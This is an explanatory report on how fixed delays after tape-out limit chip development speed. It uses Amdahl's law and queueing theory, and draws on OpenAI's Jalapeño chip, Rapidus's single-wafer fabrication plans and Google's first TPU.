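# Fabrication time, bring-up and respins: how fixed delays limit the speed of chip development

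## From finished design to working chip, and the arithmetic of a fixed delay

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, often billions of them, and the wiring that connects them. Most companies that design advanced chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Engineers call the release of the finished design tape-out. Until then the chip exists only as data, and better software or more engineers can speed up the work. After tape-out, manufacturers have to make the masks and process the wafers, and engineers have to test the chip in a laboratory. These steps take months and mostly have to happen one after another.

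Fixed delays matter more as chip design gets faster, which is already happening. OpenAI (2026) says its own AI models sped up parts of the design of Jalapeño, its first chip, which it built to run such models. To forecast how quickly AI could improve its own hardware, we need to know how much of the development cycle faster design can't shorten.

### The stages and how long they take

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide a chip project into thirteen successive stages over several years. Planners first set targets for speed, power and cost. Architects divide the chip into blocks, and engineers write each block in register transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the circuit on every tick of the clock. Verification engineers then look for errors by simulating the code or proving mathematically that it has certain properties. At this stage,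 fixing an error only requires editing the code. Verification can take up to 70% of a project's effort. Once the team has frozen the code, software translates it into logic gates, places each gate and routes the wires between them. Final checks cover timing, power and the foundry's manufacturing rules.

The length of the process depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out for its Jalapeño chip, and believes this is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. ServeTheHome's conference report, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), starts the nine months at the first RTL code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members. The figures are compatible, since planning and architecture come before RTL. A bullet point at the top of OpenAI's announcement gives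 the nine months as "from design to production", but the fuller account further down ends them at tape-out, which comes before production. Either figure is fast, since Wong and colleagues describe chip development as taking years.

After tape-out, mask makers produce the masks, the patterned plates through which a machine shines light to print each layer of the chip onto a wafer. They need the final layout because they adjust every pattern to compensate for the way light blurs at such small dimensions. In 2017, the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reported survey figures of roughly 7 to 13 days to produce and ship a mask, depending on the manufacturing process. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, but a full set adds only weeks to the schedule because mask shops work on many at once and the factory can start before the last masks arrive.

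Then the foundry builds the chip on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the design. Each layer is built on top of the one before, so a second factory cannot make layer 40 while the first is making layer 10. This makes fabrication the clearest case of a serial delay, which is time that must pass before the next step can begin, however many people or machines are available.

Published figures for fabrication time vary. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated suggests roughly one to five months, with the most advanced processes generally taking longest. It also quotes Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 article for the US industry's trade association, which put the average at 12 weeks and advanced processes at 14 to 20 weeks. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in their overview, but later give only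 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the arrival of first silicon, the first chips made from a new design. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the first because it should include mask making as well, though it may reflect the special handling that first batches often get. Three to four months agrees with Yinug's figures and looks safer for an advanced chip on an ordinary schedule, with the wafers waiting for a machine for most of that time.

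Finished wafers go to a packaging plant, which cuts them into individual chips, mounts each one in a protective case with electrical connections, and tests it. Yinug allows up to six weeks for this, and ECIA, an association of electronic component suppliers, allows four to eight. Both figures are for commercial volumes, and a laboratory that wants a few dozen samples can presumably get them sooner. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), a summary of a Reuters report, estimates about six months from tape-out to a finished chip, unless the customer pays extra for speed. The stages so far add up to a total close to that estimate.

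A finished chip may still not work. Bring-up is the first work on new chips, when engineers power them on, start their clocks and boot software. Mishra, Morad and Ziv (2017), in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, explain that even switching a chip on is hard because the circuits that would let engineers see inside it usually do not function until it has power. If the chip does not start, they have almost no information about why. Engineers therefore begin with a minimal configuration, without power management or security features, and work on getting it to start reliably, which takes from a few days to a week. Adding the features back one at a time can take several more weeks.

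Post-silicon validation, the search for design faults that earlier checks missed, then continues until the company decides to begin mass production. Mishra and colleagues say that compatibility testing alone commonly covers more than a dozen operating systems, over a hundred peripheral devices and over 500 applications. An executive at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming Silicon Bring-Up*, said that chips traditionally spent two months in the lab and then four with software teams, but that companies now want to launch much sooner. Reliability tests also run during this period. In the usual stress test, chips run under harsher conditions than they will meet in use. Wong and colleagues say this takes 72 to 168 hours, and up to 1,000 hours, or six weeks, for chips used in cars and aircraft.

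If validation finds only faults that software can work around, the design goes into production, and Yinug allows around 24 weeks for a factory to perfect the process and raise its output. A worse fault requires a respin, in which the designers correct the layout and the chip goes through mask making, fabrication and testing again. Even one respin repeats the slowest stage in the sequence.

### Amdahl's law, in months

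The standard tool for this kind of problem is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that adding processors alone could keep making computers faster. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical workloads went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be inherently sequential. A specialised machine might halve it but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third. So even if extra processors reduced the time for everything else to zero, the whole job could run only five to seven times faster. The paper contains no equations, and later writers turned its argument into the formula.

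It carries over to chips easily if one counts months instead of instructions. Let D be the months that design takes, including verification, and F the months that everything after tape-out takes. The project lasts D + F. If design becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, it lasts D/s + F, and the overall speedup is

speedup = (D + F) / (D/s + F)

As s grows, D/s shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches (D + F) / F, or 1 + D/F, but can never exceed it. If design takes as long as everything after it, even infinitely fast design would only double the pace.

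Suppose, for illustration, that design takes 15 months, masks and packaging together 1 month, wafer fabrication 4 months, and bring-up and validation 4 months. Suppose also that the first version has a serious fault and needs one respin, which adds 4 months for new wafers and 1 month for masks and retesting. The total is 29 months, 14 of them after tape-out.

| Design speed | Months with one respin | Speedup | Months without a respin | Speedup |
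|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 29 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 21.5 | 1.35 | 16.5 | 1.45 |
| 10 times faster | 15.5 | 1.87 | 10.5 | 2.29 |
| Instant | 14 | 2.07 | 9 | 2.67 |

The example's numbers are invented but fall within or close to the published ranges. Where they differ, they mostly overstate the benefit of faster design. Packaging at commercial volume can take a month by itself, and the Imagination executive's traditional pattern allows six months for bring-up and validation, compared with four in the example. Longer delays after tape-out would lower the ceiling further.

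Making design 10 times faster saves 13.5 months, and making it instant would save only another 1.5. Avoiding the respin would save 5. Past a certain point, then, a design team would do better to use its faster tools to check the design more thoroughly than to finish it sooner. One weakness of the formula is that it holds F fixed while D shrinks. If better tools prevented the respin as well as making design 10 times faster, the project would fall from 29 months to 10.5, a speedup of 2.76, which is above the formula's ceiling of 2.07. F could also grow if a team rushed to tape-out and needed two respins instead of one.

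Jalapeño allows a rough comparison with a real project. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, dates its tape-out to November 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI had engineering samples running in the lab and planned the first deployment for the end of the year, about 13 months after tape-out. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the company expected real volume only in 2027. If design took 16 months, the whole project takes 29, by coincidence the same as in the example, and instant design would have made it about 2.2 times faster. If design took nine months, instant design would have made the project at most 1.7 times faster. The comparison is rough because the 13 months run to first commercial use, not just to the end of validation. Still, by OpenAI's own count of nine months, the record-breaking design phase was already shorter than the phase that followed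 it.

A more basic objection is that Amdahl's argument assumes a problem of fixed size, as Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper. People with bigger computers often take on bigger problems, and the sequential part then becomes a small share of the total. Similarly, a chip design team with tools 10 times faster might keep its 15-month schedule and explore far more possible designs, which would result in a better chip. Amdahl's law limits only how soon the chip arrives, not how much better it is, so a forecast that relies on the law has to separate the pace of new chips from the size of the improvement each one brings.

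### Three meanings of "fixed"

So far we have treated F as a constant. In practice, people call a delay "fixed" for different reasons, so it helps to ask whether each delay is physically necessary, whether money or better organisation could shorten it, and whether other work can continue in the meantime.

Some of the time wafers spend in the factory can be cut. Michael Lercel of the equipment maker ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory running at very low utilisation can process wafers in their raw process time, which is how long they would take if they never had to wait. That is the physical minimum for a given manufacturing process, and the rest of the three or four months is queueing. There is much less room to shorten the 1,000-hour stress test. A company can buy more test chambers and stress more chips at once, but the test still takes 1,000 hours.

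A customer can pay for hot lots, batches of wafers that get priority in the factory, and Wong and colleagues estimate that this saves several weeks. Better equipment also helps, and Semiconductor Engineering described a mask-writing machine that cut the time to write a mask from 30 hours to 10. But hot lots save time by moving ahead of other batches, so a factory cannot speed up every batch this way. EmbeddedRelated points out that a factory could get close to its minimum cycle time only by accepting a lower rate of production. An AI company could therefore reasonably expect to shorten the wait for its first samples, but shortening the wait for the hundreds of thousands of chips that fill a data centre would be much harder.

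People most often overlook the third question, because overlapping the stages can shorten a project without shortening any of them. Software is the main example. Mishra and colleagues estimate that a simulation of RTL code runs about a billion times slower than the real chip, so booting an operating system, which takes seconds on silicon, would take several years. Emulators, large machines that imitate the chip in reprogrammable hardware, cut this to a few hours, so programmers can write and test most of the software before first silicon exists. Planning for post-silicon tests begins even earlier, at about the same time as product planning.

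Overlap also changes how engineers deal with faults. A programmer normally fixes one bug and moves on to the next, but a chip company cannot respin the chip for every bug. Engineers in the lab try to work around each fault so they can keep testing the same chip, and a single respin can then correct everything they have found. Mishra and colleagues note that this is difficult because the workaround has to suppress the known fault without hiding others.

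A company can also start its next chip before the current one is finished. With the 29-month project above, three teams starting about ten months apart could release a new chip roughly every ten months, though each chip would still take 29 months to develop. Customers who want a better product each year would hardly notice the long delay. It matters when the next chip depends on the last one. If the designers of the second chip need measurements from the first, or need AI models that only the first can run, they have to wait for it to come back from the factory, and adding more teams will not help. Forecasters of AI progress care about this generation time, the time for one full turn of the loop in which an improved system helps to build its successor, and it can be long even when the release interval is short.

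## Rapidus: why wafers take months and how far that can be cut

In the 29-month example, wafer fabrication takes up eight of the 14 months after tape-out, four for the first chips and four more for the respin. Rapidus, a foundry that eight Japanese companies founded in 2022, says it can cut this time by more than half. It is developing a 2-nanometre process, one of the newest generations of chip manufacturing. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, its chief executive said that standard fabrication takes 120 days in a conventional factory and would take 50 days in one built the Rapidus way. For the most urgent hot lots, the time would fall from 50 days to 15 (Koike 2025, *Up and Running with Rapidus*).

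Koike labelled the comparison a concept and gave in-house research as its source. The claim matters commercially because Rapidus is behind its rivals. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, notes that TSMC and Intel will have moved on to newer processes by 2027, and that Rapidus hopes customers will accept slightly older technology in return for speed. The 120-day baseline looks fair, since it falls within Yinug's range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Whether a factory could reduce that to 50 days depends on what happens to the wafers during that time.

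### Making the masks

The number of masks needed to make a chip rose quickly as chip features shrank. Semiconductor Engineering reported 40 to 50 mask layers for 28-nanometre chips and about 60 for 14 and 10 nanometres, and expected 80 to 85 for 7 nanometres and perhaps 100 for 5. Lithography machines, which print patterns onto wafers with light, could no longer print the finest patterns in one exposure, so manufacturers split each of those patterns between two or more masks and printed them in turn.

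Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength than the older method, and often needs one mask where that method needed several. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a talk by Rapidus executive Ishimaru (2024), charts 6.5 times as many EUV masks in a 3-nanometre chip as in a 7-nanometre one. EUV has therefore slowed the growth in the total number of masks, and 80 to 100 mask layers is a reasonable guess for a 2-nanometre chip.

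Mask making starts with software that converts the layout into instructions for a mask writer, a machine that draws the pattern on a coated plate with an electron beam. A traditional writer draws the shapes one after another, so a dense pattern takes longer. The machine that cut writing from 30 hours to 10 has 262,144 beams and takes the same time however many shapes the pattern contains. Technicians then develop and etch the plate, inspect it for defects and repair the ones they can.

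Writing the pattern takes up only a small part of the 7 to 13 days that each mask needs. Even a 30-hour writing time leaves about six days or more for data preparation, inspection, repair, shipping and waiting. In the eBeam Initiative's survey of mask makers, masks for 20 and 16 nanometres took longest. The time fell by about four days at 14 nanometres, perhaps because mask makers had got used to splitting patterns.

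The faster writers matter more for a full set. If each of 80 masks took 30 hours, a single writer would need 100 days and ten writers would need 10. At 10 hours a mask, ten writers would finish in under four days. Real sets take less time because many of the masks carry coarser patterns. A mask shop can therefore avoid most of this delay by buying more machines, whereas a wafer factory still has to make its layers in order.

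Foundries rarely publish the price of a mask set, but estimates for the most advanced processes are commonly in the tens of millions of dollars. Small customers can share the cost by putting several designs on the same wafer, and TSMC sells such a service. According to *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, by Futurum, a consulting firm that Rapidus had briefed, small customers on these shared runs have to fit in with the mask schedules of large ones. They may have to wait for the next run.

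### The same loop for every layer

Wafers travel through the factory in lots, typically 25 in a sealed container, and repeat roughly the same operations for each layer. *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication*, a 1988 study of a Hewlett-Packard research factory by Chen, Harrison and colleagues, describes this cycle.

First the factory cleans the wafer and deposits a thin film on it. It coats the film with photoresist, a substance that changes when light hits it, and a lithography machine shines light through the mask onto the photoresist. A developer washes away the exposed photoresist, which leaves the pattern of the mask on the wafer. Etching then removes the film wherever no photoresist protects it. For some layers, the factory also fires boron, phosphorus or arsenic ions into the uncovered areas to change their electrical properties. Finally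 it strips the remaining photoresist, and the wafer is ready for its next layer.

The factory inspects wafers between steps. If the pattern in the photoresist is misaligned, the factory has to strip the resist and repeat the lithography. A complicated chip in the 1980s needed about 200 steps. By the 7-nanometre generation, an advanced chip could need 600 to 1,000 or more.

Unlike cars on an assembly line, wafers in a chip factory return to the same machines many times. Lithography equipment is too expensive to install a separate machine for each layer, so a lot with 80 mask layers joins the queue for lithography 80 times. Lots on their third layer share that queue with lots on their seventieth, and a breakdown delays both.

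Engineers usually measure a factory's speed in days per mask layer, and multiplying that by the number of layers gives a rough cycle time. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories averaged 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that the best took 0.8. At those rates, a wafer with 80 layers would take about 80 to 120 days in an average factory and 64 in the best.

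| Fabrication cycle time | Days per layer with 80 layers | Days per layer with 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 days | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 15 days | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The 50-day target is somewhat faster than the best factories in Leachman's comparison. The 15-day target allows about four hours for each layer, including every deposition, exposure, etch and cleaning step and transport between machines. Time per layer is a crude measure because layers differ a lot. Before EUV, some of the finest patterns took around 60 operations each, and an ASML executive expected EUV to shorten fabrication by at least a month at 7 nanometres.

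### Why wafers wait

Chen and colleagues give an example of how little of the cycle time is spent on processing. A complicated chip of their day needed about 120 hours of processing, which is one working week for a factory running day and night from Monday to Friday, but it typically took 5 to 10 weeks to get through the factory.

The 120 hours are the raw process time, which excludes waiting. The X-factor is the fabrication cycle time divided by the raw process time, and here it is between 5 and 10. Chance and Robinson (2000), in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples*, give an X-factor of 3 as an example of a target a factory might set.

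Wafers wait because nothing in a factory happens at perfectly regular intervals. Chance and Robinson imagine a machine that takes 15 minutes to process each lot, with a new lot arriving every 15 minutes. If everything runs exactly on time, no lot waits and the machine never stops. If one lot takes 20 minutes, the next lot and all the lots behind it each wait five minutes. If a lot takes only 10 minutes, the machine stands idle until the next one arrives, and the five minutes are lost. Slow lots therefore add to the queue, while fast ones do little to shorten it unless the machine has spare time.

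The Pollaczek–Khintchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average size of this effect for one machine with randomly timed arrivals. Chance and Robinson state it for the number of lots at the machine. In terms of time, it becomes

W = t × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2

Here W is the average wait and t is the average processing time. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for utilisation, the share of the available time during which the machine is busy. The last quantity, c, measures how irregular the processing times are: it is their standard deviation divided by their average. Breakdowns and changes of settings count towards c, since the next lot has to wait through them. For a step that takes one hour, the formula gives these waits:

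| Utilisation | Wait if every lot takes exactly an hour (c = 0) | Wait if times vary widely (c = 1) | X-factor if times vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 5 |
| 85% | 2.8 hours | 5.7 hours | 6.7 |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 9.0 hours | 10 |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 19.0 hours | 20 |

Raising the machine's utilisation from 80% to 95% increases its output by about a fifth but makes the wait almost five times as long. This is because the denominator contains 1 − ρ, the machine's spare time, and with little spare time a queue takes very long to clear.

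A whole factory does better than the table suggests because several identical machines often share one queue, and most machines are less busy than the bottleneck, the most heavily loaded group. Chance and Robinson's curves for whole factories still have the same shape, with cycle times typically starting to climb steeply above about 85% of capacity. In their example, a factory can keep its X-factor at 3 while using about 80% of its maximum capacity if variability is low, but only about 45% if variability is high.

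Managers could avoid most of the waiting by buying more machines or starting fewer wafers, but both are expensive. Chen and colleagues report a rule of thumb that critical equipment should stand idle no more than 10% of the time. Reducing variability is cheaper, for example through better maintenance or steadier arrivals. Their simple queueing model came within about 10% of the performance they observed at Hewlett-Packard, which is good evidence that irregular timing causes most of the delay.

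### What hot lots cost everyone else

A hot lot skips the queue at every machine, but it still has to wait for the lot already inside. Queueing theory can also estimate how much longer this makes ordinary lots wait. On a machine at 90% utilisation with widely varying processing times, a one-hour step involves an average wait of nine hours. If hot lots use 5% of the machine's capacity, they wait a little under an hour, and ordinary lots wait 9.5 hours instead of 9. If hot lots use 20% of capacity, they wait 1.1 hours and ordinary lots wait 11.3. If half of all lots are hot, they wait 1.6 hours and the other half wait more than 16. The average over all lots stays at nine hours, because changing the order of the queue does not make the machine faster.

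In this model, a few hot lots barely delay the other lots. The delay may be longer in a real factory, which sometimes keeps a machine free for a hot lot that is about to arrive, or starts a half-empty furnace for it. If this wasted 2% of the machine's capacity, effective utilisation would rise from 90% to 92% and the average wait from 9 hours to 11.5 hours. This gives foundries good reason to ration hot lots and charge extra for them.

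By Koike's figures, hot lots in a conventional factory take 50 days. They hardly wait, so the raw process time there may be close to 50 days and cannot be longer. Ordinary lots take 120 days, so their X-factor is at least 2.4. By the same reasoning, the raw process time in the planned Rapidus factory would be 15 days or less. Better queue management alone is unlikely to achieve that. Rapidus would have to shorten the processing itself, probably by more than half. Its ordinary wafers would still spend at least 35 of their 50 days waiting.

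Special handling may explain why Wong and colleagues estimate only 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. The 50-day figure for conventional hot lots also supports this explanation, because adding one or two weeks for the first masks gives a total of 8 or 9 weeks.

### One wafer at a time

Rapidus wants to shorten processing time by treating every wafer individually. Lithography machines already do this, but conventional factories also use furnaces and other equipment that treat many wafers at once. Chance and Robinson describe a typical furnace that takes up to eight lots, or 200 wafers if the lots are full, and runs for up to twelve hours. It cannot take in another lot during a run.

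A batch furnace also causes delays before and after the run. Lots wait until enough others have arrived to fill it, then all come out together and queue at the next machine. If four lots arrive at once at a free machine that needs 15 minutes for each, they wait 22.5 minutes on average.

To measure the effect on a whole factory, Chance and Robinson simulated one with two products and 115 steps. When the factory was nearly empty, waiting for full furnaces made the average cycle time almost 70% longer than starting with whatever wafers were there. The difference disappeared when the factory was very busy, because the furnaces filled up quickly. Waiting for full furnaces did more harm when Chance and Robinson divided the same volume among seven products, because some products could not share a furnace. This result is encouraging for Rapidus, which wants to serve many small customers with different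 designs.

Single-wafer machines avoid these problems and also make smaller lots practical. Even when a machine handles wafers one by one, the first wafer in a lot must wait for the last before the container can move on. Leachman gave the example of a lithography machine that needs one minute per wafer but may hold the lot for 45 minutes. Ishimaru showed results from a simulation that Koike had published in 2000, in which single-wafer processing cut cycle times by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. The current claim of a cut from 120 days to 50, or 58%, is close to the simulation's result for 13-wafer lots. However, the starting point has varied. In the abstract of his 2024 talk, Ishimaru said that making an advanced wafer took nearly six months, while Koike used 120 days a year later.

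Koike has tried the idea before, as head of Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture between Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC. SHMJ, a Japanese museum of semiconductor history, credits Trecenti with the first mass production on 300-millimetre wafers, in March 2001, and says the company adopted single-wafer processing for its speed. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* gave Trecenti's normal pace as 1.0 day per mask layer and its record as 5.8 days for a chip with 25 layers. Trecenti told the magazine that single-wafer processing had halved its turnaround time.

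Trecenti's results support Rapidus up to a point, because they proved that a factory could work this way and gain speed. But Trecenti's normal pace was four times slower than its record, and Leachman's best factories later beat that normal pace. The record works out to 5.6 hours per layer, while Rapidus's 15-day hot lots would have to average about four hours per layer through a much more complicated process.

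Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists other drawbacks of single-wafer processing: lower output from some machines, more expensive equipment and the extra work of coordinating each wafer's route. It also warns that cycle times could even get longer. That would happen if Rapidus bought too few machines. A machine that handles fewer wafers an hour is busier at the same rate of production, and by the queueing formula, wafers wait longer for a busier machine.

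To handle the extra traffic, Rapidus has replaced the usual overhead rail with a grid that gives vehicles a choice of routes. On a rail, one waiting vehicle can block those behind it. Rapidus also expects to learn faster, because engineers can change the settings for each wafer and measure the result, whereas every wafer in a furnace gets the same treatment. Futurum says that raising yield, the share of chips that work, to a commercial level now takes about a year after tape-out on advanced processes, and that Rapidus aims for three to six months. If it succeeds, this would save customers more time than making the wafers faster.

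### What Rapidus has demonstrated

Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025. In July, Rapidus (2025) announced that it had begun to obtain electrical measurements from its first prototype wafers. According to Koike, the first lot entered the factory on 16 June and took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes to process.

That measured time is below 15 days. But the wafers were for testing transistors, so they presumably had far fewer layers than a finished chip with all its wiring. The first lot also had the factory to itself, so its time is a poor guide to how long an ordinary wafer will take among thousands of others.

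Rapidus has not yet proven the system meant to deliver the 50 days. In April 2026, Rapidus (2026) said it would install and validate the necessary equipment, transport and production management on the pilot line during the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The funding plan of Japan's industry ministry schedules the demonstration with test chips for the following fiscal year (METI, *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, 2026).

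The chips themselves are late. TrendForce (2026) cited a report that Rapidus would start making test chips to customers' designs by late 2026. In November, Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) quoted people familiar with the project as saying that the company could not yet make working SRAM, the fast memory built into almost every processor. Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule, and was at least several months behind. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, noted that the company had working transistors but seemed to find it much harder to combine them into memory cells. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported the company's reply that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its development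 details were confidential.

Rapidus's schedule for high-end AI chips slipped on 3 December. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that the company now plans to start with standard chips, between October 2027 and March 2028, and to mass-produce high-end AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later. Designers of high-end chips need a process design kit, the set of files that describes what the factory can make, and the high-performance version will not be ready until around 2028. TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips in volume. An AI company with a design ready today would get its chips much sooner from a factory that takes 120 days per wafer than from one that cannot yet make them.

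Short cycle times will be harder to achieve when the factory fills up. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) reported in July that Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies but had no committed volume order and had published no yield figure. The company plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year, and it needs the higher volume to bring its costs down. If it installs machines well ahead of orders, it could reach 50 days early on because the factory is half empty, then slow down as orders increase. The most useful evidence would be the cycle time of ordinary lots with the bottleneck machines at 85% utilisation or more.

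If Rapidus did keep to 50 days at full volume, it would also have fewer wafers to scrap than a factory that takes 120 days when a process goes wrong and nobody notices until the wafers are finished. By Little's law, another basic result of queueing theory, the number of wafers inside a factory equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time they stay. At 25,000 wafers a month, a 120-day cycle means about 100,000 unfinished wafers, and a 50-day cycle about 42,000.

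### Writing patterns without masks

A more radical way to save time is to skip the masks and draw the patterns directly on the wafer with an electron beam. IBM wanted very fast chip production as early as 1970, when Bill Harding, who managed its manufacturing research group, proposed an automated line that would make integrated circuits in less than a day instead of the usual month. Around 1980, IBM ran a quick-turnaround line that wrote wiring patterns directly onto wafers.

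Direct writing suited gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of transistors in which only the wiring differs between customers. A factory could stock wafers with the transistors already made and add the wiring to order, so customers didn't have to wait for masks or for most of the fabrication. *Fabrication of ECL gate arrays on quick turn-around line* (Watakabe, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 1983) describes a similar line, where a computer converted the design data and sent it directly to the electron-beam machine.

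The method failed in volume production because it was too slow. A lithography machine exposes a large area at once through a mask, while a beam has to draw the shapes bit by bit, repeating this for every chip on every wafer. Chip History (1999) describes machines that were much slower than promised. IBM promised 10 to 20 wafers an hour for its EL-3 machine, announced in 1981, but got 1 to 2. In 1984 the equipment maker ETEC promised 20 an hour, then considered the minimum for a viable product, and eventually lowered its specification to 1.

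Lithography machines got faster in the meantime, and by the time of Semiconductor Engineering's article the best could expose 275 wafers an hour. A factory that starts 25,000 wafers a month, with 80 layers each, needs two million exposures a month. About ten machines running nonstop could do this at 275 wafers an hour, while it would take almost 1,400 machines at two an hour.

Mask makers still use electron beams, because a mask that takes ten hours to write can then print thousands of wafers. Other forms of maskless writing remain in use for prototypes and very small production runs. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* describes a miniature factory that projects patterns onto wafers with an array of tiny movable mirrors. Yokogawa says a digital mask takes a few days, compared with several months for a mask in a large factory. Mask makers reported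 only one or two weeks, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

Even a perfect maskless machine would cut less than two months from the 29-month project, because mask-making, packaging and retesting together take only two of the 14 months after tape-out. Direct writing would lose that time again if it slowed wafer processing.

### What faster wafers would do for the 29-month project

The next table replaces the two four-month passes through the factory, each close to Koike's 120 days, with the times Rapidus promises and leaves everything else unchanged. Each speedup is relative to the original 29 months.

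| Fabrication cycle time | Months after tape-out | Total with 15 months of design | Speedup | Total with instant design | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 14 | 29 | 1 | 14 | 2.07 |
| 50 days | 9.3 | 24.3 | 1.19 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| 15 days | 7 | 22 | 1.32 | 7 | 4.1 |

At the present speed of design, even 15-day wafers shorten the project by less than a quarter. They become much more valuable once design is fast, because fabrication then makes up most of the remaining time. This is Amdahl's law applied to the steps after tape-out, and it means the incentive to build factories like this one will grow as design tools improve.

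The table probably overstates what Rapidus would add. By Koike's figures, a customer who pays for hot lots at a conventional foundry gets its wafers in 50 days. An AI company in a hurry would surely pay for both the first chips and the respin, which would put it in the second row. Rapidus could move it to the third row, saving another 2.3 months. Customers who need wafers in large volumes would gain more, because they cannot send everything as hot lots and their standard time would fall from 120 days to 50.

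If wafers took 15 days to make, the two passes through the factory would account for only one of the seven months after tape-out. Bring-up and validation would take four months, and a faster factory would not shorten them.

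## Google's first TPU and AI-designed chips: what remains when design is fast

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) went from start to deployment faster than Jalapeño, which may have had the fastest design phase of any advanced chip. Google began work on the TPU in late 2013 and had it running in its data centres about 15 months later. Jalapeño will need about 22 months from initial design to first deployment, even though its designers used AI models that did not exist in 2013. Richard Ho, who worked on the TPU and now leads OpenAI's hardware programme, links the two projects.

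### The 15 months

The TPU is a chip for running trained neural networks, which is called inference. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but could run the few programs suited to it on spare capacity for almost nothing. In 2013 a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google then started a high-priority project to build a chip with ten times the performance of graphics processors (GPUs) for the same money.

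Jouppi and colleagues say that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. They do not say when the work began, but The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, puts the start in late 2013 (quoted in OSnews). That would mean deployment in early 2015. *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017) likewise reports that TPUs have run in Google's data centres since 2015.

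The 15-month figure therefore looks right, though nearly all the evidence comes from Google. It is less clear when the 15 months began. The project started with FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but the team dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs. If the 15 months exclude that phase, the whole project took longer.

### What Google left out

The TPU designers had a limited budget and staff. According to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team*, they decided which goals needed outstanding results and which features simply had to work. Building quickly was in the first group.

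Much of the chip is repetitive. Its main unit is a grid of 256 by 256 identical circuits, each of which multiplies two small numbers and adds the result to a running total. In this design, called a systolic array, numbers pass from each circuit to its neighbour in step, so the grid needs very little logic to direct them. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) lists the removal of complex control logic as one of the design's benefits. Control takes up 2% of the TPU's area, while in a CPU or GPU it takes up far more and is much harder to design. Designers can copy one working multiplier 65,535 times, but they have to check control logic case by case.

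The TPU also lacks caches, branch prediction and other features that ordinary processors use to predict what they will need next. It has about a dozen instructions, and the server sends them to the TPU rather than the TPU fetching them itself. Jouppi and colleagues chose this arrangement to simplify design and debugging.

To avoid delaying deployment, Google put the chip on a card that plugs into existing servers as a GPU does, so it did not have to develop a new server. The disadvantage was a slow connection. In six typical applications, communicating with the server took between 11% and 76% as long as the TPU's own work.

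Google's first TPU used a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, while the Intel server processors in Google's comparison used a 22-nanometre one. The TPU's clock ran at 700 MHz, which was slow compared with the Intel chip's 2,300 MHz but faster than the 560 MHz of the Nvidia GPU in the same comparison. A slower clock gives signals more time to cross the circuit, so engineers spend less time rearranging the layout to meet timing targets.

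Jouppi and colleagues also modelled the chip they might have built with more time. They could perhaps have raised the clock speed by 50%, but this would have made almost no difference because four of the six applications spent their time waiting for memory. The TPU used DDR3, an ordinary type of server memory. Designing an interface for the faster memory used on the GPU would have made the TPU about two to three times as fast, even after allowing for communication with the server.

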